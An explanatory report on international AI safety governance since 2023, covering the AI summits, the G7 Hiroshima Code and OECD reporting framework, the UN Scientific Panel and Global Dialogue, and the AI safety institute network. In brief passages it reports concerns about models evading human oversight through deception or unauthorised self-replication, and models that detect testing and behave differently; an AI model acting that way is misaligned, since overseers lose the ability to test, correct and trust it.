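# International AI safety norms since 2023: the Hiroshima Process, the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the network of AI safety institutes

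## What are these initiatives, and how did they begin?

Since 2023 governments have tried to agree on what they expect of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mostly without passing binding law. Much of this work takes place through three international efforts. The Hiroshima Process, which the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies began in May 2023, led to a code of conduct for AI developers. The United Nations has set up a forum open to all governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a scientific panel that reports to it. In 2024 nine countries and the European Union (EU) founded a network on testing advanced AI, under the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network grew out of a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.

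### Frontier developers and the worries of 2023

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. *Frontier AI*, a UK Government discussion paper of October 2023, supplied the definition of "frontier" that governments took to Bletchley. It covers general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A model that met this definition in 2023 may therefore have fallen well behind the frontier by 2026. The paper left out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The governments at Bletchley widened the scope somewhat to include narrow systems whose capabilities could cause harm.

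The paper gave OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as examples of frontier companies, which build large language models in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word from millions or billions of documents. This phase uses the vast majority of the computing power. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on carefully selected material, so that it does particular tasks well and behaves as the developer wants. In 2023, developing one of the most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds in total, and the paper predicted that this would rise to hundreds of millions or even billions before long. Few companies can afford that, so a government that wants to influence frontier AI has only a handful of firms to deal with, though it may have no legal power over any of them.

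Governments worried about these models partly because nobody could predict their abilities well. Researchers could use "scaling laws" to forecast how accurately a model would predict the next word, based on the computing power and data used to train it, but they could not forecast which specific abilities a larger model would gain in the same way. Users and researchers also kept finding abilities that testing before release had missed. Better prompts or added tools could make a model more capable after its release, at little cost.

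The UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, a press release from the week before the summit, described two kinds of danger. Non-state groups might misuse AI to carry out cyber-attacks or design biological weapons, and people might lose control of a system that acts on its own in ways that conflict with their intentions. Experts disagreed about both, and the discussion paper *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* acknowledged that some thought such risks overstated. The paper set out to present the evidence for risk, so it is not a balanced assessment. It called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", a line that also appears in the LessWrong post *UK Government publishes Frontier AI capabilities and risks*. It also noted that the autonomous AI agents of 2023 struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops.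 The British case for a summit thus rested more on how quickly and unpredictably AI was advancing than on what the models of 2023 could already do.

### Norms, promises and legal power

A norm is a shared expectation of conduct that states or companies accept, whether or not a law enforces it. Governments adopted one in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They agreed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, to be met through measures including evaluations. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer uses to stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully.

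A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty if the company breaks it. Developers made such promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Binding authority is the legal power to demand information or access, order a change or impose a penalty. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has this power under the EU's AI Act of 2024. It can fine providers of general-purpose models and require them to hand over documents.

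The difference matters most when a developer refuses to follow a norm or keep a promise. A government can criticise the developer, but needs binding authority to make it comply.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. Government delegations met leading AI companies, civil society groups and academics, according to the roundtable notes in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The EU and twenty-eight countries, including China, the United States, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024.

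The governments said at Bletchley that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, and they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write risk-based policies at home, accepting that those policies would differ from country to country. They only "encouraged" developers to be transparent about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

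The United States announced at the summit that it would create an institute to evaluate the most advanced models, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). This US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. Britain founded its own institute, UK AISI, the same month as the summit and renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

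South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the next summit together on 21 and 22 May 2024. China Daily reported that leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. The governments issued three texts, which the Australian Government has republished under the title *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration and its annex, a statement of intent on the science of AI safety. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a longer ministerial statement. China is on neither list of signatories.

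In Seoul, the leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals", which made room on the agenda for economic policy. Yet the ministers went into more detail about the dangers than the governments at Bletchley had. They described models that could help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight through deception or by replicating without human permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They also took note of the interim edition of what became the International AI Safety Report.

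The statement of intent matters most for what came later. The leaders declared their ambition to form an international network whose members might share information about models and their risks, monitor safety incidents, and exchange or jointly build evaluations. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) described this as an agreement to launch a network of "safety institutes".

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists three objectives: access to independent, safe and reliable AI for a wide range of users, a smaller environmental burden, and effective and inclusive global governance. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the closing statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).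 The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

The Paris signatories gave priority to digital divides, innovation without market concentration, jobs and sustainability, and they discussed AI's demand for energy, which no earlier summit had done. Their one short paragraph on safety commended the work of Bletchley and Seoul and noted the resulting voluntary commitments. The word "risks" occurs once in the statement, in connection with information integrity (roughly, whether people can trust what they read and see). The statement does not mention the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. *AI Action Summit*, a report in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, described the discussion of AI risks as sidelined, and the statement supports that description.

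India held its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. World leaders, international AI firms and Indian innovators attended, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). The reported number of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration rose over the following days. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 countries and international organisations. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) listed 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran.

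The New Delhi declaration has seven pillars. The first covers affordable access to the resources that countries need to develop and use AI, and the next covers economic growth. Only the pillar on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes close to the concerns raised at Bletchley, and in it the endorsers stressed security, technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "risk" or "frontier".

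Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* summarises the summits' themes as existential risk at Bletchley, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and societal impact in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. This is broadly right, but the change was more abrupt than it suggests. Ministers in Seoul discussed the dangers in the most depth, and nine months later the Paris text gave them only a paragraph. The number of countries endorsing a summit text grew from 28 at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi.

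Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that his country would host, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Swiss government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the programme. The stated priorities again include safe use, alongside prosperity.

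### The three initiatives side by side

The Hiroshima Process began before the AI summits. G7 governments set it up at their own summit in May 2023 to promote guardrails for advanced AI, as the law firm Hunton explains in *G7 leaders agree on guiding principles and code of conduct*. On 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a set of Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct, and called on organisations that develop advanced AI to commit to the Code. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) describes the Code as voluntary. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, launched a questionnaire through which organisations publish how they apply the Code. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* presents the questionnaire as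 voluntary.

The UN came later and moved more slowly. In September 2024 its member states decided in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, to create a scientific panel and start a dialogue on AI governance. They took almost another year to settle the terms, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and write one summary report a year. The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year. It was launched on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN drives global cooperation on AI governance*, and held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The next is planned for New York in May 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

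The Network, which began in November 2024, put the Seoul statement of intent into practice. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists its ten members as of the start of 2026. Germany and Italy, whose leaders signed the Seoul statement, are not separate members, though the EU is. Kenya, which was not among the signatories, has joined. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became coordinator for 2026.

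| | Hiroshima Process | UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founder** | G7 governments, May 2023 | UN General Assembly, resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Governments that took up the Seoul statement of intent, November 2024 |
| **Members** | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part | Dialogue: all governments, plus companies, researchers and civil society as participants. Panel: 40 experts | Early 2026: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US |
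| **Instrument** | Guiding Principles, Code of Conduct, Reporting Framework | Annual meeting with a co-chairs' summary; annual scientific report | Shared methods for evaluating AI; joint technical work |
| **Audience** | Organisations that develop advanced AI | Governments first, then everyone with a stake in AI | Evaluators, AI companies and policymakers |
| **Legal force** | None; companies choose whether to take part | None over states or developers; the Panel's reports must be "non-prescriptive" | None of its own; each member has only the powers its own law gives it |

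The three initiatives involve the same companies in different ways. G7 governments wrote down what a responsible developer should do. The UN gave every state a place in the discussion, including the many with neither a frontier developer nor a testing institute. Governments used the summits to announce institutes that test models, and then to link those institutes. A developer in California could describe its practices in the OECD questionnaire, let CAISI or UK AISI test a model, and send a delegate to the Global Dialogue without coming under the authority of any of the three initiatives.

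Governments have loosely linked the three initiatives in their official texts. The G7 leaders wrote in October 2023 that they looked forward to the Bletchley summit. In Seoul, leaders promised to keep supporting the use of the Hiroshima Code, and the Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN dialogue. No higher body divides the work among the three or settles differences between them.

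China belongs to neither the G7 nor the Network, so the UN Dialogue is the only one of the three initiatives that includes both the Chinese and American governments. But the General Assembly limited both the Dialogue and the Panel to the non-military domain.

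## What does the Hiroshima Process ask of developers, and what has it delivered?

G7 governments ask AI developers to follow the Code of Conduct and publish an account of how they do so. By 30 November 2026, 44 organisations had published at least one account, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft but not Meta or xAI. The OECD, which runs the Reporting Framework, publishes these accounts without checking whether they are true.

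### The principles and the Code of Conduct

The Guiding Principles of October 2023 briefly state what organisations developing advanced AI should do, and the Code, issued the same month, expands them into eleven "actions" with examples. In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers combined the Code with a version of the principles written for everyone who designs, deploys or uses AI, and called the result the Comprehensive Policy Framework. *Documents of Achievement*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, collects the framework's texts.

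G7 leaders presented the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* as a temporary measure. They called on organisations to follow its actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". They also promised to propose tools for monitoring whether organisations do so.

Four of the actions deal with how a developer handles risk:

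- **Action 1:** test systems throughout their life, and especially before release, using both internal teams and independent outsiders.
- **Action 2:** look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, for example by paying people who find flaws.
- **Action 5:** adopt and disclose policies for managing risk, and train staff to follow them.
- **Action 6:** protect model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) and other valuable assets from outsiders and from the developer's own staff.

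Three more concern what a developer tells other people:

- **Action 3:** publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new release, with details of the safety tests.
- **Action 4:** share information about risks and incidents with other companies, governments, researchers and the public.
- **Action 7:** use watermarks or similar techniques, where feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated content.

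The other four range more widely:

- **Action 8:** give priority to research on reducing risks.
- **Action 9:** give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.
- **Action 10:** help to develop international technical standards and use them.
- **Action 11:** manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Action 1 contains the most specific passage on danger. The G7 lists seven kinds of risk that testers should consider, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The list also covers bias, privacy and disinformation, so it goes well beyond the catastrophic risks that dominated discussion at Bletchley Park.

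The Code lists subjects for developers to consider, but it contains no test that a developer could clearly fail. It sets no capability threshold at which a company must stop and no minimum amount of testing, and it softens many of the actions with "as appropriate". It also does not rank the actions by importance, so digital literacy has the same formal standing as protection against weapons misuse.

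### The Friends Group and the search for a monitoring tool

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 to bring in countries outside the G7. Membership is voluntary and signals support for the process. The group had grown to 66 countries and regions by 16 March 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). CAIDP is an advocacy group and belongs to a companion body for organisations.

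That companion body, the Partners' Community, began in February 2025 with 16 organisations and had 38 by March 2026. Its members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the World Bank and the World Economic Forum. They help Friends Group governments put the process into practice and encourage developers to report. Joining the Friends Group gives a government no power over developers. The group announced an Action Plan for the year at its second in-person meeting, in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026.

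The promised monitoring tool took longer. G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, in March 2024 gave the job to the OECD, which drafted a questionnaire with advice from companies, academics and civil society. The OECD piloted it from 9 July to 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations in 10 countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Participants included developers of advanced AI, start-ups, research institutes and firms that sell AI compliance and auditing services. After the pilot, the OECD planned to shorten the questionnaire where it duplicated other reporting schemes, build an online form and create a brand for participating organisations.

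The Reporting Framework opened on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline of 15 April. Ten large companies had already pledged to report in the first round, as CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* noted. Nine of them reported in April, and Amazon followed on 31 October.

### How an organisation reports

An organisation may report if it is based in a member country of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in a jurisdiction that has adopted the OECD's Recommendation on AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed outside study of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting scheme, lists these conditions. Researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote it together. China belongs to neither organisation, so the rule probably excludes developers based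 there.

The organisation next fills in a questionnaire. Version 1, set out in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risk (8 questions);
2. managing risk and securing information (8);
3. reporting publicly on AI systems (5);
4. governance and incident management (8);
5. labelling AI-generated content (2);
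6. research on safety and on risks to society (4);
7. wider benefits, such as education and the UN's development goals (4).

Each section covers one or more of the Code's actions. Most questions in version 1 call for free-text answers, with no page limit. Organisations decide whether to describe the whole company, particular models or both, and must confirm that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge.

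Before publishing a report, OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible place, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not assess the substance of the report, according to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The OECD may ask for supporting information that it does not publish. It then publishes the full report online and lists the organisation, with its name and logo, under the "HAIP Brand".

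The OECD states beside its public list of reports that a listing is not an endorsement of the organisation's practices or AI systems, or a certification that it complies with the Code. It adds that the submitting organisation alone is responsible for the report's accuracy.

Organisations must complete a new report at least every 12 months. The OECD may delist one that misses this deadline, ignores a request for a further submission, gives false information or acts inconsistently with its own report. Delisting for a broken promise is the closest thing to a penalty in the Hiroshima Process. But OECD staff do not investigate what companies write, so they would probably learn of a false statement or broken promise only from a journalist, a researcher or someone inside the company.

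### An example: reporting incidents

In action 4 of the Code, the G7 asks developers to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents". The information may include evaluation reports and details of dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers should share it with the public and, "as appropriate", with public authorities. The G7 did not define an incident, name an authority to receive reports or set a deadline for them.

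The OECD spread this action over several questions. The closest match is question 4f in version 1, which covers whether and how an organisation shares information about AI incidents with relevant stakeholders, and whether it reports such information publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered it in their first reports, published on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's answer was yes, "when appropriate". In OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company listed four routes:

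- direct contact with customers, partners or researchers;
- disclosures to regulators where the law requires them;
- public posts about incidents with a broader impact;
- voluntary exchanges, such as sharing test results with research partners.

It added that it weighs transparency against security and confidentiality when deciding how much to disclose. In another answer, it wrote that it logs significant incidents, looks for their root causes and keeps the records for audits.

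In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answered question 4f in two sentences. The first directed readers to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a website on its safety practices, as most of the report's answers do. In the second, Anthropic said it had signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Neither sentence directly addressed public reporting.

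OpenAI described more channels, while Anthropic named one specific arrangement. Neither company gave the number of past incidents, a threshold for telling a government or a time limit. Readers could not tell from either answer whether a particular incident would become public. Both answers still met the OECD's requirements because each company had entered a response.

The reports can also leave out some of what a company does. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) noted that Anthropic regularly published detailed accounts of people trying to misuse its Claude models, which the company's answer to 4f did not mention. The institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, found no information on an Anthropic framework for reporting serious incidents.

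The lack of a shared definition still mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objected that OpenAI had signed an EU code with deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but accepted that some misaligned behaviour falls outside the code's categories.

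### Who has reported, and who has not

Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, a figure also given in *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Only six more reported over the next year. The total rose sharply after the OECD introduced version 2.0 of the questionnaire.

| Date | Organisations with a published report | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of April 2025 | 19 | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications |
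| Late November 2025 | 24 | Bogen and colleagues |
| 4 May 2026 | 25 | CAIDP |
| 30 November 2026 | 44 | Count from the OECD list |

The last figure includes organisations that reported in 2025 and have not done so since. The OECD's list of 30 November 2026 contains 60 reports: 25 under version 1 and 35 published on or after 2 October 2026. Sixteen of those 35 came from organisations that had reported before, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and, almost certainly, Google. (Two American entries on the list lack a company name, but CAIDP names Google among the first reporters.)

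The other 19 came from newcomers, ten of them French. No French organisation had reported under version 1. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, which may explain much of the increase. The newcomers include Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, and RATP, which runs public transport in Paris.

Nine organisations that reported in the first version, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported again by 30 November. By then, Amazon's only report was 13 months old and SoftBank's was more than 19 months old. The OECD's rules allowed it to remove both companies from the HAIP Brand. Their reports were still on the public list.

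Meta, xAI and Mistral had published no report. Meta and xAI are American and Mistral is French, so all three are eligible. Mistral had pledged in May 2026 to report under version 2.0, according to the OECD (2026). Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also absent. A government relying on these reports to follow frontier AI development would have a partial account of several American companies and nothing from some of their main competitors.

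### What the first reports contained

In September 2025 the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of the first 20 reports. According to the OECD (2025), many organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways of finding and reducing risk. These included adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and using AI tools to study how models behave. Larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices than smaller organisations.

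The analysts also found that approaches to identifying risk varied as much as the risks themselves. The OECD's summary of the main findings, *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management*, describes signs of a "cultural shift towards voluntary transparency". The evidence for that is thin, because the 20 organisations volunteered and described their own conduct. Their reports cannot show how the rest of the industry behaves or whether any company changed its practices because of the Code.

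The evidence is better for a modest effect inside companies. Participants told the OECD that writing a report helped them build expertise and coordinate between departments, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also notes. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the reporting organisations, mostly Japanese companies, and found that their motives for taking part varied. The interviewees objected to the researchers' idea of scoring or ranking the reports. Their objection is understandable, since they had volunteered the information, but a ranking would have let outsiders compare companies easily.

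The reports were already difficult to compare. Bogen and colleagues examined the 24 available in late November 2025, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. About a third relied heavily on links to other websites, and some organisations marked several questions as not applicable. In only eight of the 24 reports did the organisation write mainly as a developer of AI, while in six it wrote mainly as a deployer, meaning an organisation that puts AI systems to use.

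Part of the problem is that companies were writing for different readers. According to the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework*, some wanted to show governments they were ready for future rules, some wanted to reassure business customers, and others were writing for the general public or their own employees. A customer may want a short assurance that its data are safe, whereas a safety researcher wants to know which tests a model failed. With no agreed reader, companies had little reason to include the detail a researcher needs.

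Hersey (2025) reached a similar view of the OECD's findings in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, written for the news service MLex, and blamed the wide variation partly on the unstructured questionnaire. Hersey also noted that many organisations cited EU legislation as an influence on their AI governance. Some of the conduct described in these voluntary reports may therefore owe more to law than to the Hiroshima Process.

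### Version 2.0

Bogen and colleagues recommended defining the audience more clearly, raising public awareness and strengthening verification of what companies write. In December 2025, G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand. The OECD tested a revised questionnaire with organisations from seven countries and launched it in Paris on 28 May 2026.

Version 2.0 is mainly meant to make responses easier to compare. Respondents first state whether they develop models, build applications on top of models or deploy AI systems. The form then marks the questions recommended for each role. Many questions now have tick boxes, so researchers can count how many organisations claim a given practice. The boxes are usually followed by space for an explanation. Organisations can also cite tools and metrics from an existing OECD catalogue.

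The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* separates points about incidents that version 1 had combined. Organisations tick whether they receive incident reports from third parties, share them, or both. They indicate whether public authorities, users, researchers and other groups have permanent or occasional access to their reporting channels. They also tick whether they share information publicly, privately with partners or with regulators, and describe what kind of information they share. A two-sentence reply like Anthropic's would leave several of these boxes empty. The incident questions cover only procedures, so organisations are not asked how many incidents occurred or what happened in them.

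Some additions apply directly to frontier developers. The OECD now asks:

- how an organisation decides that a severe risk has become unreasonable, with a reference to the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul;
- who has the authority to release a model, and what evidence that person or body needs;
- whether any national AI safety or security institute takes part in testing;
- what controls apply to agentic AI, meaning systems that can plan and act with some independence.

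An organisation with no formal risk thresholds may describe its general decision process instead.

Yet the OECD promoted the new version chiefly as a service to smaller firms. It said the new version would have a simpler form and extend the framework "beyond large model developers", with a particular focus on small and medium-sized enterprises. Yasushi Masaki, a deputy secretary-general of the OECD, argued that reporting would help AI to spread across industries. G7 leaders had expressed similar priorities in June 2025, when they launched a plan to encourage the adoption of AI and cited the Hiroshima Process as a way to build trust.

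More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 by the day after its launch. Fewer than half of those on the OECD's pledge list had published a report by 30 November 2026. The OECD will use the reports it received by 1 September in its next analysis, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

### Wider participation and weaker scrutiny

Supporters of wider participation argue that AI needs a common baseline of disclosure. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* argues that standard questions encourage every organisation involved in making or using AI to adopt good practices, and that the answers can inform later technical standards. Enterprise customers could also use the reports to compare suppliers. Including deployers could improve safety too, because a hospital or transport operator decides where to use an AI system and who supervises it, and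 a frontier developer may know little about those choices.

A common form also makes gaps easier to see. If every model developer has to state whether a national institute took part in its testing, a journalist can list those that answered no. In version 1, such facts were hard to find in long passages of free text.

The opposing argument is that the number and variety of participants are a poor measure of the Code's success. G7 leaders wrote the Code for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", because a single dangerous model could harm people in many countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supplied three of the 35 reports published under version 2.0 by 30 November 2026. The OECD could report progress on participation without learning anything more about those three companies or persuading Meta or xAI to take part.

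Tick-boxes may also make a frontier developer's answers less informative. A tick beside independent testing does not show who did the testing, how long they had or what they found. Version 1 allowed equally vague answers, but it did not offer companies a list of good practices to choose from.

In version 2.0, a deployer can tick a box to show that it has left certain security duties to the company that supplies its model. This is reasonable for a small business that cannot inspect the model itself, but its assurance is then only as good as the supplier's practices, and the OECD does not verify the supplier's report either.

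Wider participation has probably not reduced the scrutiny of frontier developers, because the Reporting Framework provided very little to begin with. Version 2.0 is a better questionnaire, with some more precise questions for model developers and answers that should be easier to compare. But it standardizes only how companies describe their conduct, which is much weaker than setting a common standard for that conduct. A company can answer every question and still decide for itself how much testing is enough.

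The reporting process still lacks independent checks on frontier developers' claims, and reports from the frontier developers that have not taken part. More reports from small firms will not fill these gaps. CAIDP welcomed the first company reports in June 2025 but urged G7 leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. The OECD could already take a less ambitious step. Because organisations now declare their role, its next analysis could present model developers' answers separately and show which questions each developer did not really answer.

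## What did the UN create, and what came out of Geneva?

The UN created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue, neither of which has power over states or companies. The two diplomats who chaired the Dialogue's first full session, in Geneva in July 2026, later published a non-binding summary. They named four areas where views were converging, and frontier models were not among them.

### From an advisory report to a resolution

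UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in October 2023. The body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel and a twice-yearly policy dialogue. That same month, member states took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the broader Pact for the Future, but left the details for later.

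Spain and Costa Rica led several months of talks on those details in New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). UN General Assembly negotiators tightened the exclusion of military AI. In the opening lines of a June 2025 draft, they used the words "non-military domain" to describe the commitments in the Compact. By 17 July they had applied the limit directly to the Panel and the Dialogue, and the final resolution kept that wording.

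The boundary is awkward for frontier AI because a hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model. In its first report, the Panel treated the misuse of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate wherever the military domain is involved, but it still discussed misuse by non-state groups.

### What the Dialogue may discuss and produce

In resolution 79/325 the UN General Assembly described the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing lessons. It tied those discussions to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to closing digital divides, and it listed seven topics:

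- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and build AI;
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications;
- the compatibility of different approaches to governing AI;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

A delegate could raise the conduct of frontier developers under several of these headings, but the resolution does not contain the words "frontier", "developer" or "evaluation".

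The Assembly asked for only one document from each Dialogue, a summary drafted by two Co-Chairs. The Assembly's president appoints them, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. States do not have to approve the summary, so a government that dislikes a passage can ignore it.

The Assembly also gave the two bodies no new money. It told Guterres to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be made public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for or otherwise supported the Panel's first report, and the Panel's secretariat acknowledged that the work could not have been done without them. Publishing donors' names guards against hidden influence, but the Panel's work could still suffer if a donor stopped paying.

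### Who sits on the Panel, and who voted against it

More than 2,600 people applied to join the Panel through an open call. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's digital technology office and UNESCO reviewed the applications, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended 40 candidates to the General Assembly. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, and no UN employee could serve.

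No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Companies in the United States and China build almost all the leading general-purpose models, yet the two countries together have only four of the 40 seats. Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis have one each.

The Panel's members review existing research. The Assembly gave them no power to test a model or demand information from a company, and their reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel can therefore report that outsiders rarely check developers' safety claims, but it is not supposed to tell governments to require such checks.

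The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members on 12 February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

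The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*.

Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated, who Ukraine said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. States voted on the list as a whole, so they could not reject individual candidates. Two American scientists now serve on the Panel, although the US government opposed it.

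Several supporters made requests when they voted. Britain urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

### What the Panel found

The panel's members first met in March 2026 and released their Preliminary Report on 1 July, five days before the Geneva meeting. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described this report as a "broad consensus" and added that no member had to endorse every point in it. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

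The Panel's main conclusion is that AI is improving faster than people can measure or govern it. It cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Many standard tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Some models may also have memorised the answers in training, and others may detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

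Companies also hold most of the evidence about their own models. They design most of the safety evaluations, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess. It concluded that without such assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It also noted that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but the developers set those thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them.

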